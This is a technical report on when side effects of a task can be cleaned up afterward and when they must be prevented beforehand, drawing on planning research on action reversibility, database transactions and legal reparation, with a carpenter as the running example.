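# When Cleaning Up After a Task Is Enough and When Harm Has to Be Prevented Beforehand

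## Four ways to deal with the damage a task may do

Most tasks change more of the world than they need to. Whoever carries out a task can prevent the unwanted changes or repair them afterward. Repairing them is often easier, but sometimes it does not work at all. Researchers in two branches of computer science, automated planning and database theory, have worked out in some detail what this depends on. Automated planning studies how to find sequences of actions that reach a goal, and database engineers have to decide what to do about an operation that fails halfway. Lawyers know a version of the problem as reparation.

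A carpenter builds a shelf in a workshop that she shares with others. When she finishes, sawdust covers the floor and six clamps from a colleague's rack are lying on her bench. To get one long board, she sawed up a plank that turned out to be a colleague's only one. The varnish has filled the room with fumes, and the man at the next bench breathes them for an hour before anyone opens a window. These are side effects, changes that a task causes but that are not part of its goal. She can sweep up the sawdust and return the clamps, but she can't uncut the plank. Opening the window clears the air but doesn't undo the man's exposure to the fumes.

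### Prevention, abort, undo and compensation

Prevention is a constraint or check applied before an action so that the harm does not occur, as when a carpenter asks whose plank it is before she saws. *The First Law of Robotics* (Weld and Etzioni, 1994) showed how to build such checks into planning software. In one of its examples, a program told to bring disk use below 90% does so by deleting irreplaceable files. The paper's remedy is a constraint called dont-disturb, for instance "never delete a file that has no copy on tape". Before the planner adds an action to its plan, it compares every effect of the action with every constraint. If an effect violates a constraint, the planner has four options. It can keep the action if the forbidden condition already held at the start, because the action then makes nothing worse. If the effect occurs only in certain circumstances, it can arrange for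 other circumstances. It can make the effect harmless, for example by copying the file to tape first. If none of these works, it has to drop the action and look for another way to reach the goal. Prevention can therefore allow an action to go ahead, as when a carpenter opens the window before she varnishes.

Aborting means stopping partway through a plan by an exit prepared in advance. The carpenter might first fit the shelf together with clamps and no glue, so that she can still take it apart and put the boards away. Walking off with the glue half set is not aborting, because she has prepared no exit and would leave a ruined joint with somebody else's clamps stuck to it. In databases the word has a stricter sense. A transaction is a group of actions that the system treats as one unit, and as Gray (1981) explained in *The Transaction Concept*, it either commits, so that all its effects stand,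 or aborts, so that none of them survive. Better machines do not remove the need for this exit, because by the figures Gray cites, at least one transaction in a hundred fails from data-entry or authorization errors.

Undo restores the exact state before an action, which also removes the action's result. Database engineers call it rollback, and *Recovery within Long Running Transactions*, by Colombo and Pace, describes it as a perfect reversal that leaves no evidence of the action or of its reversal. It works only for reversible actions, those after which some sequence of available actions leads back to the earlier state (the next section separates several kinds). The carpenter can undo the borrowing of the clamps but not the saw cut. Gray gave other examples of actions that can't be undone in *A Conversation with Jim Gray*, published in the programming magazine Dr. Dobb's. A hole drilled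 in metal stays drilled. If he hands someone a dollar bill, he can ask for it back, but asking is a new action and the other person has to cooperate.

The last way is compensation, a further action that leads to an acceptable state without restoring the original one. For example, the carpenter buys her colleague a new plank. Gray traces the idea to bookkeeping, where accountants never alter the books. When they find an error, they annotate it and add a correcting entry. Similarly, an employer who has underpaid someone makes a second payment. Colombo and Pace add that refunding a bank transfer in full does not undo it, because the account still shows both entries. The difference between compensating and undoing hardly matters to a bank customer, but it may matter to the plank's owner if the old plank had a grain that the new one lacks, or if he needed the old one that day. Sagas, which are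 long database transactions that commit step by step, rely on compensation throughout.

### Cleanup and its target

Cleanup means actions taken after a task to remove its unwanted effects while keeping its result. It differs from undoing the task, which would remove a carpenter's new shelf along with the sawdust. Cleanup has to reverse some changes, perhaps compensate for others, and leave alone the one change the task was meant to make.

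Database theory is of limited help here because it was developed mostly to deal with failure. In the usual life cycle that Colombo and Pace describe, the system stores a compensation each time a step succeeds, runs the stored compensations if a later step fails, and discards them if the whole transaction succeeds. Their example is an online bookshop that takes books from stock, packs them, charges the customer and books a courier. If the courier booking fails, the shop refunds the customer, unpacks the parcel, puts the books back in stock and sends an email. If the booking succeeds, the shop discards the instructions for these steps. Cleanup after a successful task has to start just when the system discards its compensations, so somebody has to plan for it separately.

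Besides dont-disturb, Weld and Etzioni defined a weaker constraint, restore, for conditions that an agent may change during a task as long as they hold again when it finishes. For example, software that decompresses old mail files to search them should compress them again afterwards. A dont-disturb constraint overrides a direct order, so the agent refuses a task that it can achieve only by destroying protected files. But if the agent can obey an order only by leaving a file uncompressed, it obeys, because orders take priority over restore.

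When the carpenter cleans up, she aims for the cleanup target, a state in which the task's goal holds and everything else that matters is either as it was before the task or as it would have been without it. These can differ, and a model of states and actions makes the choice between them easier to see.

### The planning model

The model represents the world as a list of questions, each with a fixed set of possible answers. A state consists of one answer to each question. An action has a precondition, the answers that must hold before anyone can perform it, and an effect, the answers that it changes. All other answers stay the same. A plan is a sequence of actions that leads from the starting state to one where the goal holds. Side effects arise because the goal usually specifies only a few of the answers, so many different final states satisfy it, some much messier than others.

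The notation here follows Chrpa, Faber and Morak, in *Universal and Uniform Action Reversibility*. Let $V$ be the set of variables, each with its own domain of values. A state $s$ gives every variable $v$ a value $s[v]$. An action is a pair $a = (\mathrm{pre}(a), \mathrm{eff}(a))$, where both parts assign values to some of the variables. The action is applicable in $s$ if $s$ agrees with $\mathrm{pre}(a)$, and the result function $\gamma$ then gives the next state:

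$$\gamma(s,a)[v] = \begin{cases} \mathrm{eff}(a)[v] & \text{if } \mathrm{eff}(a) \text{ gives } v \text{ a value,} \\ s[v] & \text{otherwise.} \end{cases}$$

For a sequence of actions, we apply $\gamma$ once for each action, in order. Given a starting state $I$ and a goal $G$ that assigns values to some of the variables, a plan is a sequence of actions $\pi$ such that $\gamma(I,\pi)$ agrees with $G$. A state is a dead end for a goal if no sequence of available actions leads from it to that goal.

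A small workshop can be described with three variables: shelf (no or yes), floor (clean or dusty) and clamps (on the rack or on the bench). The goal is only that shelf = yes. The action "build" has the precondition shelf = no and clamps = bench, and the effect shelf = yes and floor = dusty. The clamps start on the rack, so the carpenter must borrow them before she can build. Applying $\gamma$ to "build" then sets shelf to yes and floor to dusty, and leaves clamps unchanged. Afterwards, sweeping changes only floor, and returning the clamps changes only clamps.

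| After the action | Shelf | Floor | Clamps |
|---|---|---|---|
| (start) | no | clean | rack |
| borrow | no | clean | bench |
| build | yes | dusty | bench |
| sweep | yes | clean | bench |
| return | yes | clean | rack |

The plan proper ends with "build". Undoing "build" would return to the row above it, where there is no shelf. The cleanup target is the last row, which is the state that a builder with no side effects would have left. If $M$ is the set of variables that matter, a target $t$ has $t[v] = G[v]$ for every variable that the goal mentions and $t[v] = I[v]$ for every other variable in $M$. Weld and Etzioni's restore constraint has the same exception. A condition $C$ that held at the start must hold at the end, unless the goal entails that $C$ is false. "There is no shelf on the wall" held at the start, but the goal entails that it is false, so it need not be restored.

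We can add a fourth variable, plank, with the values whole and cut, and an action "saw" that changes it from whole to cut. No action changes it back. The carpenter can finish the shelf either way, but if the plank matters, every state with plank = cut is a dead end for the cleanup target. A planner that checks only whether the task can still succeed will not detect these dead ends.

Not every irreversible action does this sort of damage. Chrpa and colleagues point out that reversible actions cannot lead to dead ends, but an irreversible action need not lead to one either. *Where 'Ignoring Delete Lists' Works* (2011), a study of standard planning problems, includes a criterion under which an action needs no inverse if the plan needs it at most once, because its results stay in place, and if it uses up nothing but its own preconditions. The carpenter roughly meets this criterion when she glues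 her own boards into the shelf, since she will never get them apart again but has no reason to try.

All of this rests on strong assumptions. *Deterministic Representation and Acting* (Nau, 2025) lists those of the classical model: a finite, static world, just one actor, no concurrent actions, no explicit time and no uncertainty. Weld and Etzioni also give their agent complete and correct information about the starting state. A shared workshop violates nearly all of these assumptions. Some are fairly easy to relax in theory. *Cost-Sensitive Reversibility of Non-Deterministic Actions* (Canonaco, Pozanco and Borrajo, 2026) lets an action have several possible outcomes, so that the result function gives a set of states instead of one, and assigns a cost to the way back from each.

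Assuming a single actor in a static world also hides the choice between two cleanup targets, the state before the carpenter started and the state that would exist if she had done nothing. These are the same if only she changes anything. But if a colleague moves his toolbox from the floor to a cupboard while she is working, they differ, and restoring the earlier state would require her to put the toolbox back on the floor.

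International lawyers have argued over the same two readings. The International Law Commission (1993), a UN body that drafts rules of international law, had to define the restitution that a state owes after a wrongful act. It chose the situation before the act, because one can establish that as fact without reconstructing what would otherwise have happened, and it left losses in the meantime to separate compensation. The UN General Assembly's *Draft Articles on the Responsibility of States for Internationally Wrongful Acts* (2001) keep that choice. For reparation as a whole, though, the classic standard, from the Chorzów Factory case, is hypothetical. *Revisiting the Chorzów Factory Standard of Reparation* quotes the court's demand for the situation that would "in all probability" have existed had the act not occurred. The baseline for environmental damage in the European Union's *Directive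 2004/35/EC of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2004) is also hypothetical and has to be estimated from the best information available. In a workshop where other people are busy, the hypothetical reading is surely the right one, because under the other the carpenter would have to reverse her colleagues' work, but it means she can no longer rely on a photograph taken that morning to show what she should restore.

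### Five conditions for reliable cleanup

No single source contains the following list. It puts together points from the planning, database and legal work above, and it organises the rest of the report. Cleaning up afterwards is reliable when:

1. a path of available actions leads from the state after the task to the cleanup target;
2. following that path does not destroy the task's result;
3. following it does not destroy what others did in the meantime;
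4. someone notices the damage in time and has the information, the authority and the means to act;
5. the restored state fully captures what matters.

The sawn plank fails at once because there is no path to the target. The demand to spare the task's result is a further requirement, because a path that ends with the shelf on the wall may still involve taking it down along the way. Suppose one of the clamps has ended up behind the shelf, where the carpenter can reach it only by taking the shelf down. She can take it down, fetch the clamp and hang it again, but if someone calls her away in the middle, the shelf is left off the wall. Cleanup can also make new mess. Weld and Etzioni give the example of crumbs from a kitchen counter landing on a clean floor, and they have the planner check cleanup actions for side effects just as it checks other actions.

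Other people cause a different problem. A colleague finds the clamps on the carpenter's bench and uses them there to hold a chair he is gluing. Nothing changes in the three-variable model. The clamps are on the bench, "return" is applicable, and its effect is the one the carpenter wants, but when she carries it out, the chair comes apart.

Cleaning up requires someone who notices the damage, knows enough to undo it and is able to act. The classical model leaves out almost all of this, since it assumes that the agent has full information and that time does not pass. A carpenter who never looked where the clamps were hanging cannot put them back properly, even if the borrowing was reversible. Colombo and Pace point out that returning to an earlier state requires a record of either past states or the actions performed, and that a record of actions helps only someone who knows how to reverse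 them. The carpenter may also be unable to act, for example because the colleague's rack is in a locked room. Delay can also rule out a reversal that was possible an hour earlier. In Colombo and Pace's bookshop example, if a customer cancels an order and the shop does not stop the shipment in time, it can only send an apology.

In the fumes example, a cleanup can restore every variable in the model and still leave harm behind. Suppose the model has a variable for the workshop air, which is either clear or foul. After the carpenter opens the window, the air is clear again and every variable has its target value, but the man at the next bench has a headache. Adding a variable for what he has breathed in would capture the harm, but no action would restore that variable, so the case would resemble the plank. The choice between these descriptions is partly a modeling convention, but without the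 added variable the cleanup looks complete when it is not. The European Union's directive makes some allowance for this kind of harm to water, protected species and natural habitats. Even a polluter that fully restores the baseline owes additional improvements for the time during which the damaged resource could not serve its normal function. In planning, a restore constraint misses such harm because it applies only to the final state. A dont-disturb constraint on the air applies after every action, so it would have required the carpenter to open the window first.

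## When an action can be reversed

The first of the five conditions is that a path to the cleanup target exists. Planning theorists have mostly studied undo, where the path leads back to the exact state before the action. Cleanup has to keep the goal while restoring the rest, which raises separate problems, but the theory of undo is much more developed and shows that people can mean many different things when they call an action reversible.

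In *Plan Reversals for Recovery in Execution Monitoring*, Eiter, Erdem and Faber describe a shopper who takes the wrong, more expensive milk from the shelf and finds out at the till that she cannot pay. If she notices earlier, she can put the milk back, take the right one and carry on with her list. In a later paper, *Undoing the effects of action sequences* (2008), they asked which sequences of actions an agent can undo and which are "committed choices". They point out that an ordinary planner knows its goal, whereas the goal in undoing is whatever state the agent was in before it acted. Checking beforehand whether an action is reversible therefore requires considering every state in which the agent might perform it.

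### From which states, and by which plan

Let $S$ be a set of states. An action $a$ is reversible in $S$ if, for every state $s$ in $S$ where $a$ is applicable, there is a sequence $\pi$ of available actions such that

$$\gamma(\gamma(s,a),\pi) = s.$$

The sequence that undoes an action may differ from state to state. If a single sequence $\pi$ works for all the states in $S$, the action is uniformly reversible and $\pi$ is its reverse plan. An action that is reversible in $S$ is universally reversible if $S$ includes every state in which the action applies. An action is irreversible in $S$ if it cannot be undone for any state in $S$, and it is neither reversible nor irreversible in $S$ if it can be undone for only some of them. These definitions come from *On the Reversibility of Actions in Planning* (Morak, Chrpa and colleagues, 2020).

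Whether a reversible action is also uniformly reversible depends mostly on whether the agent has to remember the earlier state to undo it. The carpenter slides the fence of her table saw, the guide that sets the width of the cut, to 30 cm without looking at where it stood. This is universally reversible, since she can restore any earlier setting by sliding the fence again. But it is not uniformly reversible, because "slide it to 45 cm" works only if the fence was at 45 cm before, and nothing in the workshop now shows where it was. If the action were uniformly reversible, she could write down the steps for undoing it in advance and follow them without any record of the earlier state.

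Chrpa and colleagues give the example of a truck that can load and unload packages at three places, connected by one-way roads from A to B, from B to C and from C to A. The drive from A to B is reversible because the truck can return to A through C. The same route works wherever the packages are, so the drive is universally and uniformly reversible. Without the road from C to A, the truck could never return to A, and the drive would be universally irreversible.

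Now suppose that each place has room for only one vehicle. The truck can enter a place only if it is free, and the place it leaves becomes free. The truck can drive from A to B whenever B is free, but the way back requires C to be free. The drive is therefore no longer universally uniformly reversible, though it is still uniformly reversible in the states where C is free.

In the other states, whether the drive from A to B can be reversed depends on what is standing at C. If it is a second truck that the same dispatcher commands, the drive can still be reversed, but this takes more steps. The second truck drives to A, the first to C, the second to B, the first to A and the second to C. These five drives return both trucks to where they were before the drive from A to B. If C holds a wreck that nobody can move, the drive is irreversible. So whether an action can be reversed, and in how many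 steps, can depend on a parking place that the action does not involve.

### The 2021 theorem

The truck example illustrates a general result that Chrpa and colleagues proved in 2021. It has two assumptions. Every variable must have at least two possible values, and the action $a$ may change only variables that its precondition mentions. Then $a$ is universally uniformly reversible if and only if it has a reverse plan $a_1, \dots, a_k$ in which every action stays within the variables of the precondition:

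$$\mathrm{vars}(a_i) \subseteq \mathrm{vars}(\mathrm{pre}(a)) \quad \text{for } i = 1, \dots, k.$$

One direction is easy to prove. The precondition of $a$ fixes its variables to the same values every time someone performs $a$. A plan that reads and changes only these variables therefore runs the same way each time and leaves the other variables unchanged, so if it reverses $a$ in one state, it reverses $a$ in every state that meets the precondition.

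For the other direction, suppose that a reverse plan works everywhere but one of its actions involves some further variable $v$, such as whether C is free. If the first such action requires $v$ to have a particular value, the plan fails in states where $v$ has another value. If it sets $v$ to a value, two starting states that differ only in $v$ become the same state, and no continuation can lead back to both. Either case contradicts the assumption that the plan works everywhere.

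The second assumption excludes cases like the saw fence. The carpenter can move the fence from any starting position, so many different earlier states lead to the same later state, and no single plan can reverse the move in every case.

The theorem is useful because it shrinks the problem. To check whether the drive from A to B in the first example can be reversed, a program can ignore the packages and consider only the truck's position. A similar simplification can prove that an action is irreversible. The program keeps all the actions but deletes from them every variable outside the precondition, which can only make them easier to perform. If the action can't be reversed in this simplified model, it can't be reversed in the full one.

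When an action fails the test, Chrpa and colleagues suggest adding conditions to its precondition and testing it again. The drive passes if the truck may leave A only when both B and C are free. In practice, this means checking C before the truck leaves, which counts as prevention.

### Why checking beforehand is hard

Without restrictions, deciding whether an action is reversible is PSPACE-complete, and so is deciding whether a plan exists at all. PSPACE is the class of problems a computer can solve with memory that grows no faster than a fixed power of the size of the problem's description, however long the computation takes. A PSPACE-complete problem belongs to this class and is at least as hard as every other problem in it.

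*On Action Reversibility in Lifted Planning*, by Morak, Chrpa and colleagues, describes a construction that connects planning to checking whether an action can be reversed. The construction takes any planning problem and adds a blank state outside it, along with two actions. The action "start" leads from the blank state to the problem's starting state, and "end" leads from any state where the goal holds to the blank state. The only way to reverse "start" is to reach the goal and then perform "end", so "start" is reversible exactly when the planning problem has a solution. A fast method for checking reversibility would therefore also be a fast method for planning.

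Part of the difficulty is that the sequence of actions needed to undo an action can be extremely long compared with the description of the problem. For example, a six-digit car odometer that only counts upward can be described with six variables. In this model, driving one kilometre is reversible, because the display shows the old number again after another 999,999 kilometres.

This result concerns the worst case, and many actual cases are easy. But it does mean that nobody should expect a checker to be both quick and always able to answer. A practical checker has to be allowed to answer "unknown", and an agent with a lot to lose should probably treat that answer like "irreversible". Searching only for short reverse plans makes the problem somewhat easier. According to Faber, Morak and Chrpa (2021), in *Determining Action Reversibility in STRIPS Using Answer Set and Epistemic Logic Programming*,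 the universal uniform case is then NP-complete, which means roughly that a proposed reverse plan is quick to verify, though finding one may take a long time. Eiter and colleagues' program builds a library of reverse plans before the agent starts. Looking one up later is fast, in some cases taking time proportional to the length of the sequence. Morak and colleagues extended the 2021 theorem from single actions, such as loading one particular package onto one particular truck, to general rules, such as loading any package onto any truck, so one check covers every instance.

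Daum, Torralba and colleagues, in *Practical Undoability Checking via Contingent Planning*, built a checker that does not need to examine states one by one. Earlier programs mostly looked for a single inverse action, which misses simple cases. An aeroplane that has burned fuel on a flight cannot restore the earlier state just by flying back, but it can refuel, fly back and refuel again. The new checker uses a contingent planner, a program that plans under uncertainty and can branch on what it observes. The planner is given what the action changed, but not the values of the variables the action left alone. For each of these variables, it keeps markers for the value before the action and for whether the variable has that value now. Its goal is a state in which every variable has the value it had before the action.

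The observations are necessary. In a satellite benchmark, the checker had to find a way to reverse switching off an instrument. Switching the instrument back on wipes its calibration, so the satellite has to turn to a calibration target, recalibrate and turn back, and the route depends on where the satellite was pointing. The checker took 261 seconds to find a plan, which has 20 ordinary actions and 6 observations. It found most of the other reversal plans in less than a second.

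In most of their tests, Daum and colleagues counted a return as successful if everything that was true before the action was true again, even if something else had become true as well. In 9 of the 35 benchmark domains, a simple one-step test could settle whether each action was reversible. In 17 others, the checker proved for many actions that even this looser kind of return was not always possible.

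A test of whether an action can always be undone also covers states that can never arise. In a bartending benchmark, putting down a glass fails the test because of states in which the glass is both in the bartender's hand and on the table. The same thing happened with a model of 35 operations that administrators use to manage rented computers on Amazon's cloud service. An older checker reported that starting a stopped machine was irreversible, because its input did not include the fact that a stopped machine never has a network address. After an administrator added such facts by hand, the older checker found only one operation that could not be undone, creating a group of machines that grows and shrinks with demand. The new method works out such facts automatically.

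### Undoing a whole plan

A task usually takes several actions. Suppose a plan $a_1, \dots, a_n$ leads through the states $s_0, s_1, \dots, s_n$. In a deterministic world with one actor, the agent can return from $s_n$ to $s_0$ exactly when every action was reversible in the state where the agent took it, meaning that the agent can return from each $s_i$ to $s_{i-1}$.

If every step is reversible, the agent can undo the steps in reverse order, going from $s_n$ to $s_{n-1}$ and so on down to $s_0$. Daum and colleagues use this chain in one of their proofs. For the converse, suppose there is a way back from $s_n$ to $s_0$, and let $a_i$ be any step. From $s_i$, the agent can finish the plan to reach $s_n$, take the way back to $s_0$, and then repeat the first $i-1$ steps. This brings it to $s_{i-1}$, so $a_i$ is reversible.

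The result can be pictured by drawing states as points and actions as arrows between them. A strongly connected component is a largest possible group of points in which every point can be reached from every other along the arrows. An action is reversible in a state if its arrow from that state stays inside one component. A plan is reversible if it never leaves the component where it began. A plan that leaves cannot return, because if it could, the points on both sides would belong to the same component.

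So one irreversible step makes the whole plan impossible to undo. When the carpenter saws her colleague's plank, she leaves the component she started in, and nothing she does afterwards can return her to it. An agent that wants to be able to undo everything can therefore check each step just before taking it, without analysing the whole plan. Daum and colleagues mention a planner for autonomous spacecraft that had to follow a similar rule. It could use actions without an undo only to repair failures.

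Undoing a plan doesn't require reversing each action separately. On the roads with limited parking, a truck that has driven from A to B and then to C can return with a single drive from C to A. Reversing the two drives separately would take four drives.

This example also shows why the result holds only for ways back that may depend on the state. Driving from A to B has no reverse plan that works in every state, because C may be occupied. The two drives together do have one, because the truck can complete them only if C was free, so it can always drive from C to A afterward. Eiter and colleagues give this as one reason for studying whole sequences, since a sequence may have a fixed reverse plan even when its individual actions have none. This is consistent with the result, because the first drive has a way back in every state where the truck can complete both drives.

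The proof relies on both assumptions because the agent has to be able to repeat its first steps with the same results. It cannot count on this if other people are changing the workshop or if its own actions sometimes go wrong.

### When outcomes are uncertain

*Weak and Strong Reversibility of Non-deterministic Actions*, by Med, Chrpa and colleagues, covers actions that may not turn out as intended. In its model, the agent sees which of an action's possible outcomes has occurred. A fixed sequence of actions is of little use here, so the agent follows a policy, which is a rule for what to do in each state. An action is weakly reversible if, after each of its outcomes, the policy has some chance of leading back to the state before the action. It is strongly reversible if the policy is certain to lead back eventually. This certainty depends on a fairness assumption that an agent who keeps repeating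 an action will eventually see each of its possible outcomes.

In one example from Med and colleagues, someone airs a room by opening a closed door and a closed window. Closing the door sometimes fails, which is harmless because the person can try again. Closing the window sometimes breaks it, and no action can repair it, so airing the room is only weakly reversible. They then change the example so that the window can break only if the door is open. The person can now keep trying the door until it shuts and then safely close the window, so airing the room is strongly reversible from the state with both closed.

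Weak reversibility can be of little use, because it requires only that an attempt to reverse the action could succeed. In another of the examples, a bowling alley's machine resets all the pins, and rolling a ball counts as reversing this because the ball might knock over exactly the pins that were down before.

The 2021 theorem still holds in part. If an action changes only variables in its precondition, a policy that uses only those variables still works everywhere. But a universal policy may now use other variables too. If a signal showed whether the direct road to A was open, one policy could send the truck at B straight back when it was open and round by C when it was not, which a fixed sequence could not do.

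Requiring a guarantee also makes reversibility harder to check. *Non-deterministic Action Reversibility* (Med, Morak and colleagues, 2025) proved that checking weak reversibility is still PSPACE-complete, while checking strong reversibility is EXPTIME-complete, which means that in the worst case the time needed grows exponentially with the size of the problem. If a single policy has to work for all states, two attempts to return to different starting states may also pass through the same intermediate state, where a policy that looks only at the current state cannot tell them apart. This is the same problem as in the saw fence example, except that it arises partway along the path.

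### What the way back costs

Driving 999,999 kilometres to reset an odometer counts as a reversal under all these definitions. To rule out such cases, Canonaco and colleagues give every action a positive cost and define two budgets for reversing an action. For the weak budget, they find the lowest-cost successful way back from each possible outcome and take the highest of these costs. The strong budget is the lowest worst-case cost among policies that guarantee a return.

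One example is a program that shops online for a user. It can search for a product, add it to the cart, remove it, place the order, cancel an order that has not shipped and return one that has. Returning an order costs 10, and every other action costs 1. Adding a product to the cart has two possible outcomes. If the product is in the cart, the program can remove it, and if the product has become unavailable, the program can search again. Either action costs 1 and leads back to the state in which the program had found a product but not yet added it, so adding to the cart is reversible at a guaranteed cost of 1.

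To reverse placing the order, the program must restore the state with the product in the cart. If the order has not shipped, the program cancels it, searches for the product and adds it again, for a total cost of 3. If the order has shipped, the program returns the product at a cost of 10, then searches and adds it again, for a total of 12. The weak budget is therefore 12. There is no finite strong budget, because adding the product can fail any number of times. Each failure costs 2, one for the failed attempt and one for the new search, so the total for a shipped order after $k$ failures is $12 + 2k$. Under the fairness assumption, the program does eventually restore the state.

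The average cost can be low even when the worst case has no limit. If adding failed one time in ten, reversing a shipped order would cost about 12.2 on average. Canonaco and colleagues leave averages out because planning models of this kind have no probabilities. The worst case is also unlimited only because the original state must be restored exactly. A customer who has sent back the wrong shoes seldom needs them in her cart again. If it is enough that the order no longer stands, the cost is never more than 10.

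The paper suggests that software agents could use the strong budget to decide when to ask a human. An agent would go ahead with actions that have a small guaranteed bound and ask before taking any others. Someone would first have to work out the bound for each of the agent's tools.

Canonaco and colleagues tested the idea on Med and colleagues' benchmarks, which contain 1,871 actions in 20 domains. They looked for policies that work in every state and use only the variables in the action's precondition.

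| What the test found | Actions |
|---|---|
| guaranteed return at a bounded cost | 383 |
| guaranteed return, but without a bound on the cost | 506 |
| possible return, no guarantee found | 11 |
| in every state, some outcome without a way back | 158 |
| not settled | 813 |

The bounds that existed were low, with a median of 1 and a maximum of 2 if each action counts as 1. The median weak budget is 5. The weak figures include the 506 actions without a bound, which the strong figures leave out, so the lower strong median does not show that guarantees need only a small budget. Of these 506 actions, 504 come from a single domain about air travel. Med and colleagues correctly classified them as strongly reversible, but someone budgeting for the reversal would also want to know that there is no upper limit. The proportions in the table reflect the choice of benchmarks more than they reflect actions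 in general.

The test is also conservative by design. It covers only part of the model, so it may miss easier ways back, and some of the 506 actions may have a bound after all. The 813 unsettled actions are a large share, and many are unsettled because they change something their precondition does not mention, as when the carpenter moves the fence. No single policy can then guarantee a return from every state, but each state may still have its own way back.

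### Reversible in which model?

Whether an action is reversible depends on which variables the model contains and which actions are available. Adding a variable can make a reversible action irreversible, but it can't make an irreversible action reversible, because any way back in the more detailed model is also a way back in the simpler one. For example, sawing a plank is reversible in a model that has no variable for the plank, but may become irreversible once that variable is added. Making another action available can create ways back but can't remove any.

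The choice of model can therefore easily decide whether an action counts as reversible. A planning benchmark about watching a film includes an action that rewinds the tape. Daum and colleagues found that this action cannot be undone, only because the model records that someone has rewound the tape and has no action that deletes the record. Similarly, a model with a clock that only runs forward has no reversible actions. A model with very few variables may have no irreversible actions, so a proof that an action is reversible is reliable only if the model includes the variables that matter.

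Action costs depend on the modeller in the same way. Canonaco and colleagues repeated their test with two other sets of costs, in which actions that involve more variables or have more possible outcomes cost more. Every action stayed in the same row of the table, but the average weak budget rose from 4.5 to 17.2 with one set and to 19.6 with the other. None of these costs comes from real expenses, since most of the benchmarks do not include any. Some of the cloud operations that Daum and colleagues examined require stopping and restarting a server. Reversing such an operation may take only a few actions in the planning model, but it may cost a company more than the original mistake if customers cannot reach the server in the meantime.

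## When cleaning up can be left until last

When cleaning up, the carpenter has to leave the shelf on the wall and put everything else in order. Planning theorists have studied a similar problem since the 1970s. They ask when a planner can finish one part of a goal, called a subgoal, before starting the next. In "do the task, then clean up", the task's result is one subgoal and the good order of everything else is another. None of the papers below is about cleaning up, so we are the ones applying their results to it, still assuming that nobody else changes the workshop in the meantime.

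Let $T$ be the task's goal and $C$ the condition that everything else that matters is in order, so that a cleanup target is a state where both hold. Let $E$ be the set of states in which someone who aims only at $T$ may end up. Cleaning last is safe if, for every state $s$ in $E$, there is a sequence of available actions $a_1, \dots, a_k$ such that

$$\gamma(s, a_1 \dots a_i) \text{ satisfies } T \text{ for } i = 0, \dots, k, \quad \text{and} \quad \gamma(s, a_1 \dots a_k) \text{ satisfies } C.$$

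In words, the cleanup must be possible from wherever the task happens to end, and the shelf must stay up the whole time.

The word "every" makes this condition demanding. Suppose the carpenter has a long board of her own next to her colleague's plank. She can clean up afterwards if she uses her board, but not if she saws the plank. Cleaning last is not safe here, even though a harmless plan exists, because a carpenter who thinks only about the shelf may pick up either piece. A rule against sawing other people's wood would make it safe by removing the bad states from $E$. In this way, a few checks beforehand can keep later cleanup possible.

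### Independent and serializable subgoals

Roughly, subgoals are independent if an agent can plan for each one separately and carry out the plans one after another in any order. This makes planning much easier. *Merging Separately Generated Plans with Restricted Interactions* (Yang, Nau and Hendler, 1992) summarizes a 1987 result by Richard Korf. A search with $b$ possible actions at each of $d$ steps covers $b^d$ sequences, and solving $n$ independent subgoals in turn divides both $b$ and $d$ by $n$. With ten actions, ten steps and two subgoals, one search of ten billion sequences becomes two searches of $5^5 = 3{,}125$ sequences each.

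Subgoals are serializable if there is some order in which an agent can always achieve them one after another without breaking any it has already achieved. *Structure and Complexity in Planning with Unary Operators* (2011) attributes this definition to Korf as well. If no order works, the subgoals are non-serializable. Serializable subgoals don't bring as clear a saving as the one above, but Yang and colleagues note that protecting finished subgoals often rules out many actions. While she cleans, the carpenter can ignore actions that would take the shelf down. The cleanup may still be impractically long, since some problems with $n$ serializable subgoals have only exponentially long solutions.

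Barrett and Weld divided serializable subgoals further in 1994. Subgoals are trivially serializable if every order works. They are laboriously serializable if some order works but at least one in $n$ of the possible orders can break a finished subgoal, where $n$ is the number of subgoals. The small workshop from the first section has three subgoals (shelf up, floor clean, clamps on the rack), and only two of the six possible orders succeed, both starting with the shelf. The floor is clean at the start, so a planner that takes the floor first marks it as done without doing anything, then covers it with sawdust. Most cleanup subgoals are probably laboriously serializable, because they tend to be conditions that already held before the task began.

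Knowing the right order for a set of goals can make planning much easier. Chen, Hofmann and colleagues (2025), in *Satisficing and Optimal Generalised Planning via Goal Regression (Extended Version)*, analysed a simple method that takes the goals one at a time and finds a shortest plan for each, starting from wherever the last plan ended. If the method can find each of these plans in polynomial time, then deciding whether the whole problem has a solution also takes polynomial time when every order works, but is NP-complete when only some order works, because the method may have to try a great many orders. Doing the task before the cleaning settles part of the order, but the cleaning jobs may still interfere with each other, as when someone sweeps the floor and then brushes off the bench.

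Chen and colleagues also tried the method on 38 domains from planning competitions, taking the goals of each problem in random order. It produced plans for 1,184 problems within the time and memory limits, and 590 of those plans, about half, were valid. Every plan was valid in 13 domains, and none was valid in 11. These benchmarks were not about tidiness, so the results don't show how often cleanup works. They do suggest that ignoring the other goals for a while is a reasonable risk in some domains but not in others.

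Even independent subgoals can be worth planning together. In an example from Yang and colleagues, John needs bread and milk. He lives a mile from the bakery and a mile from the dairy, and the shops are a mile and a half apart. Two separate trips total four miles, while one round trip to both shops is three and a half. Cleaning last can save effort in the same way, because a carpenter who builds three shelves can sweep once. Work on one subgoal can also make another easier, which Nau (1993) calls an enabling-condition interaction. Moving a block from one stack to another also clears the block underneath it. Similarly, building a shelf uses boards that would otherwise be in the way when the carpenter sweeps.

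### Plans on paper and plans already carried out

Kambhampati, Ihrig and Srivastava (1996), in *A Candidate Set based analysis of Subgoal Interactions in conjunctive goal planning*, argued that serializability depends on what the partial plan looks like as well as on the workshop. A partial plan's candidate set is all the complete plans it could still become. Two subgoals interact badly if a plan for one leaves no candidate that achieves both. By their account, the earlier definitions of serializability differ only in the class of partial plans they assume.

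Two parcels have to reach the moon on a rocket that can fly there once and cannot return. One planner can add new actions only at the end of its plan. It plans "load, fly, unload" for the first parcel, which strands the second on Earth. Another planner requires only that loading come before the flight and unloading after it, so it inserts another "load" before take-off for the second parcel. The problem is the same for both planners, but the subgoals interfere only for the one that cannot insert actions earlier in its plan.

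Barrett and Weld built an artificial domain with up to fifteen goals, in which the action for each goal destroys a condition that the action for the previous goal needs. This is like painting a floor in strips from the far wall to the door, where each wet strip blocks the way to the one behind it. The goals are trivially serializable for a planner that leaves the order of its actions open as long as possible, but laboriously serializable for one that fixes the order as it goes.

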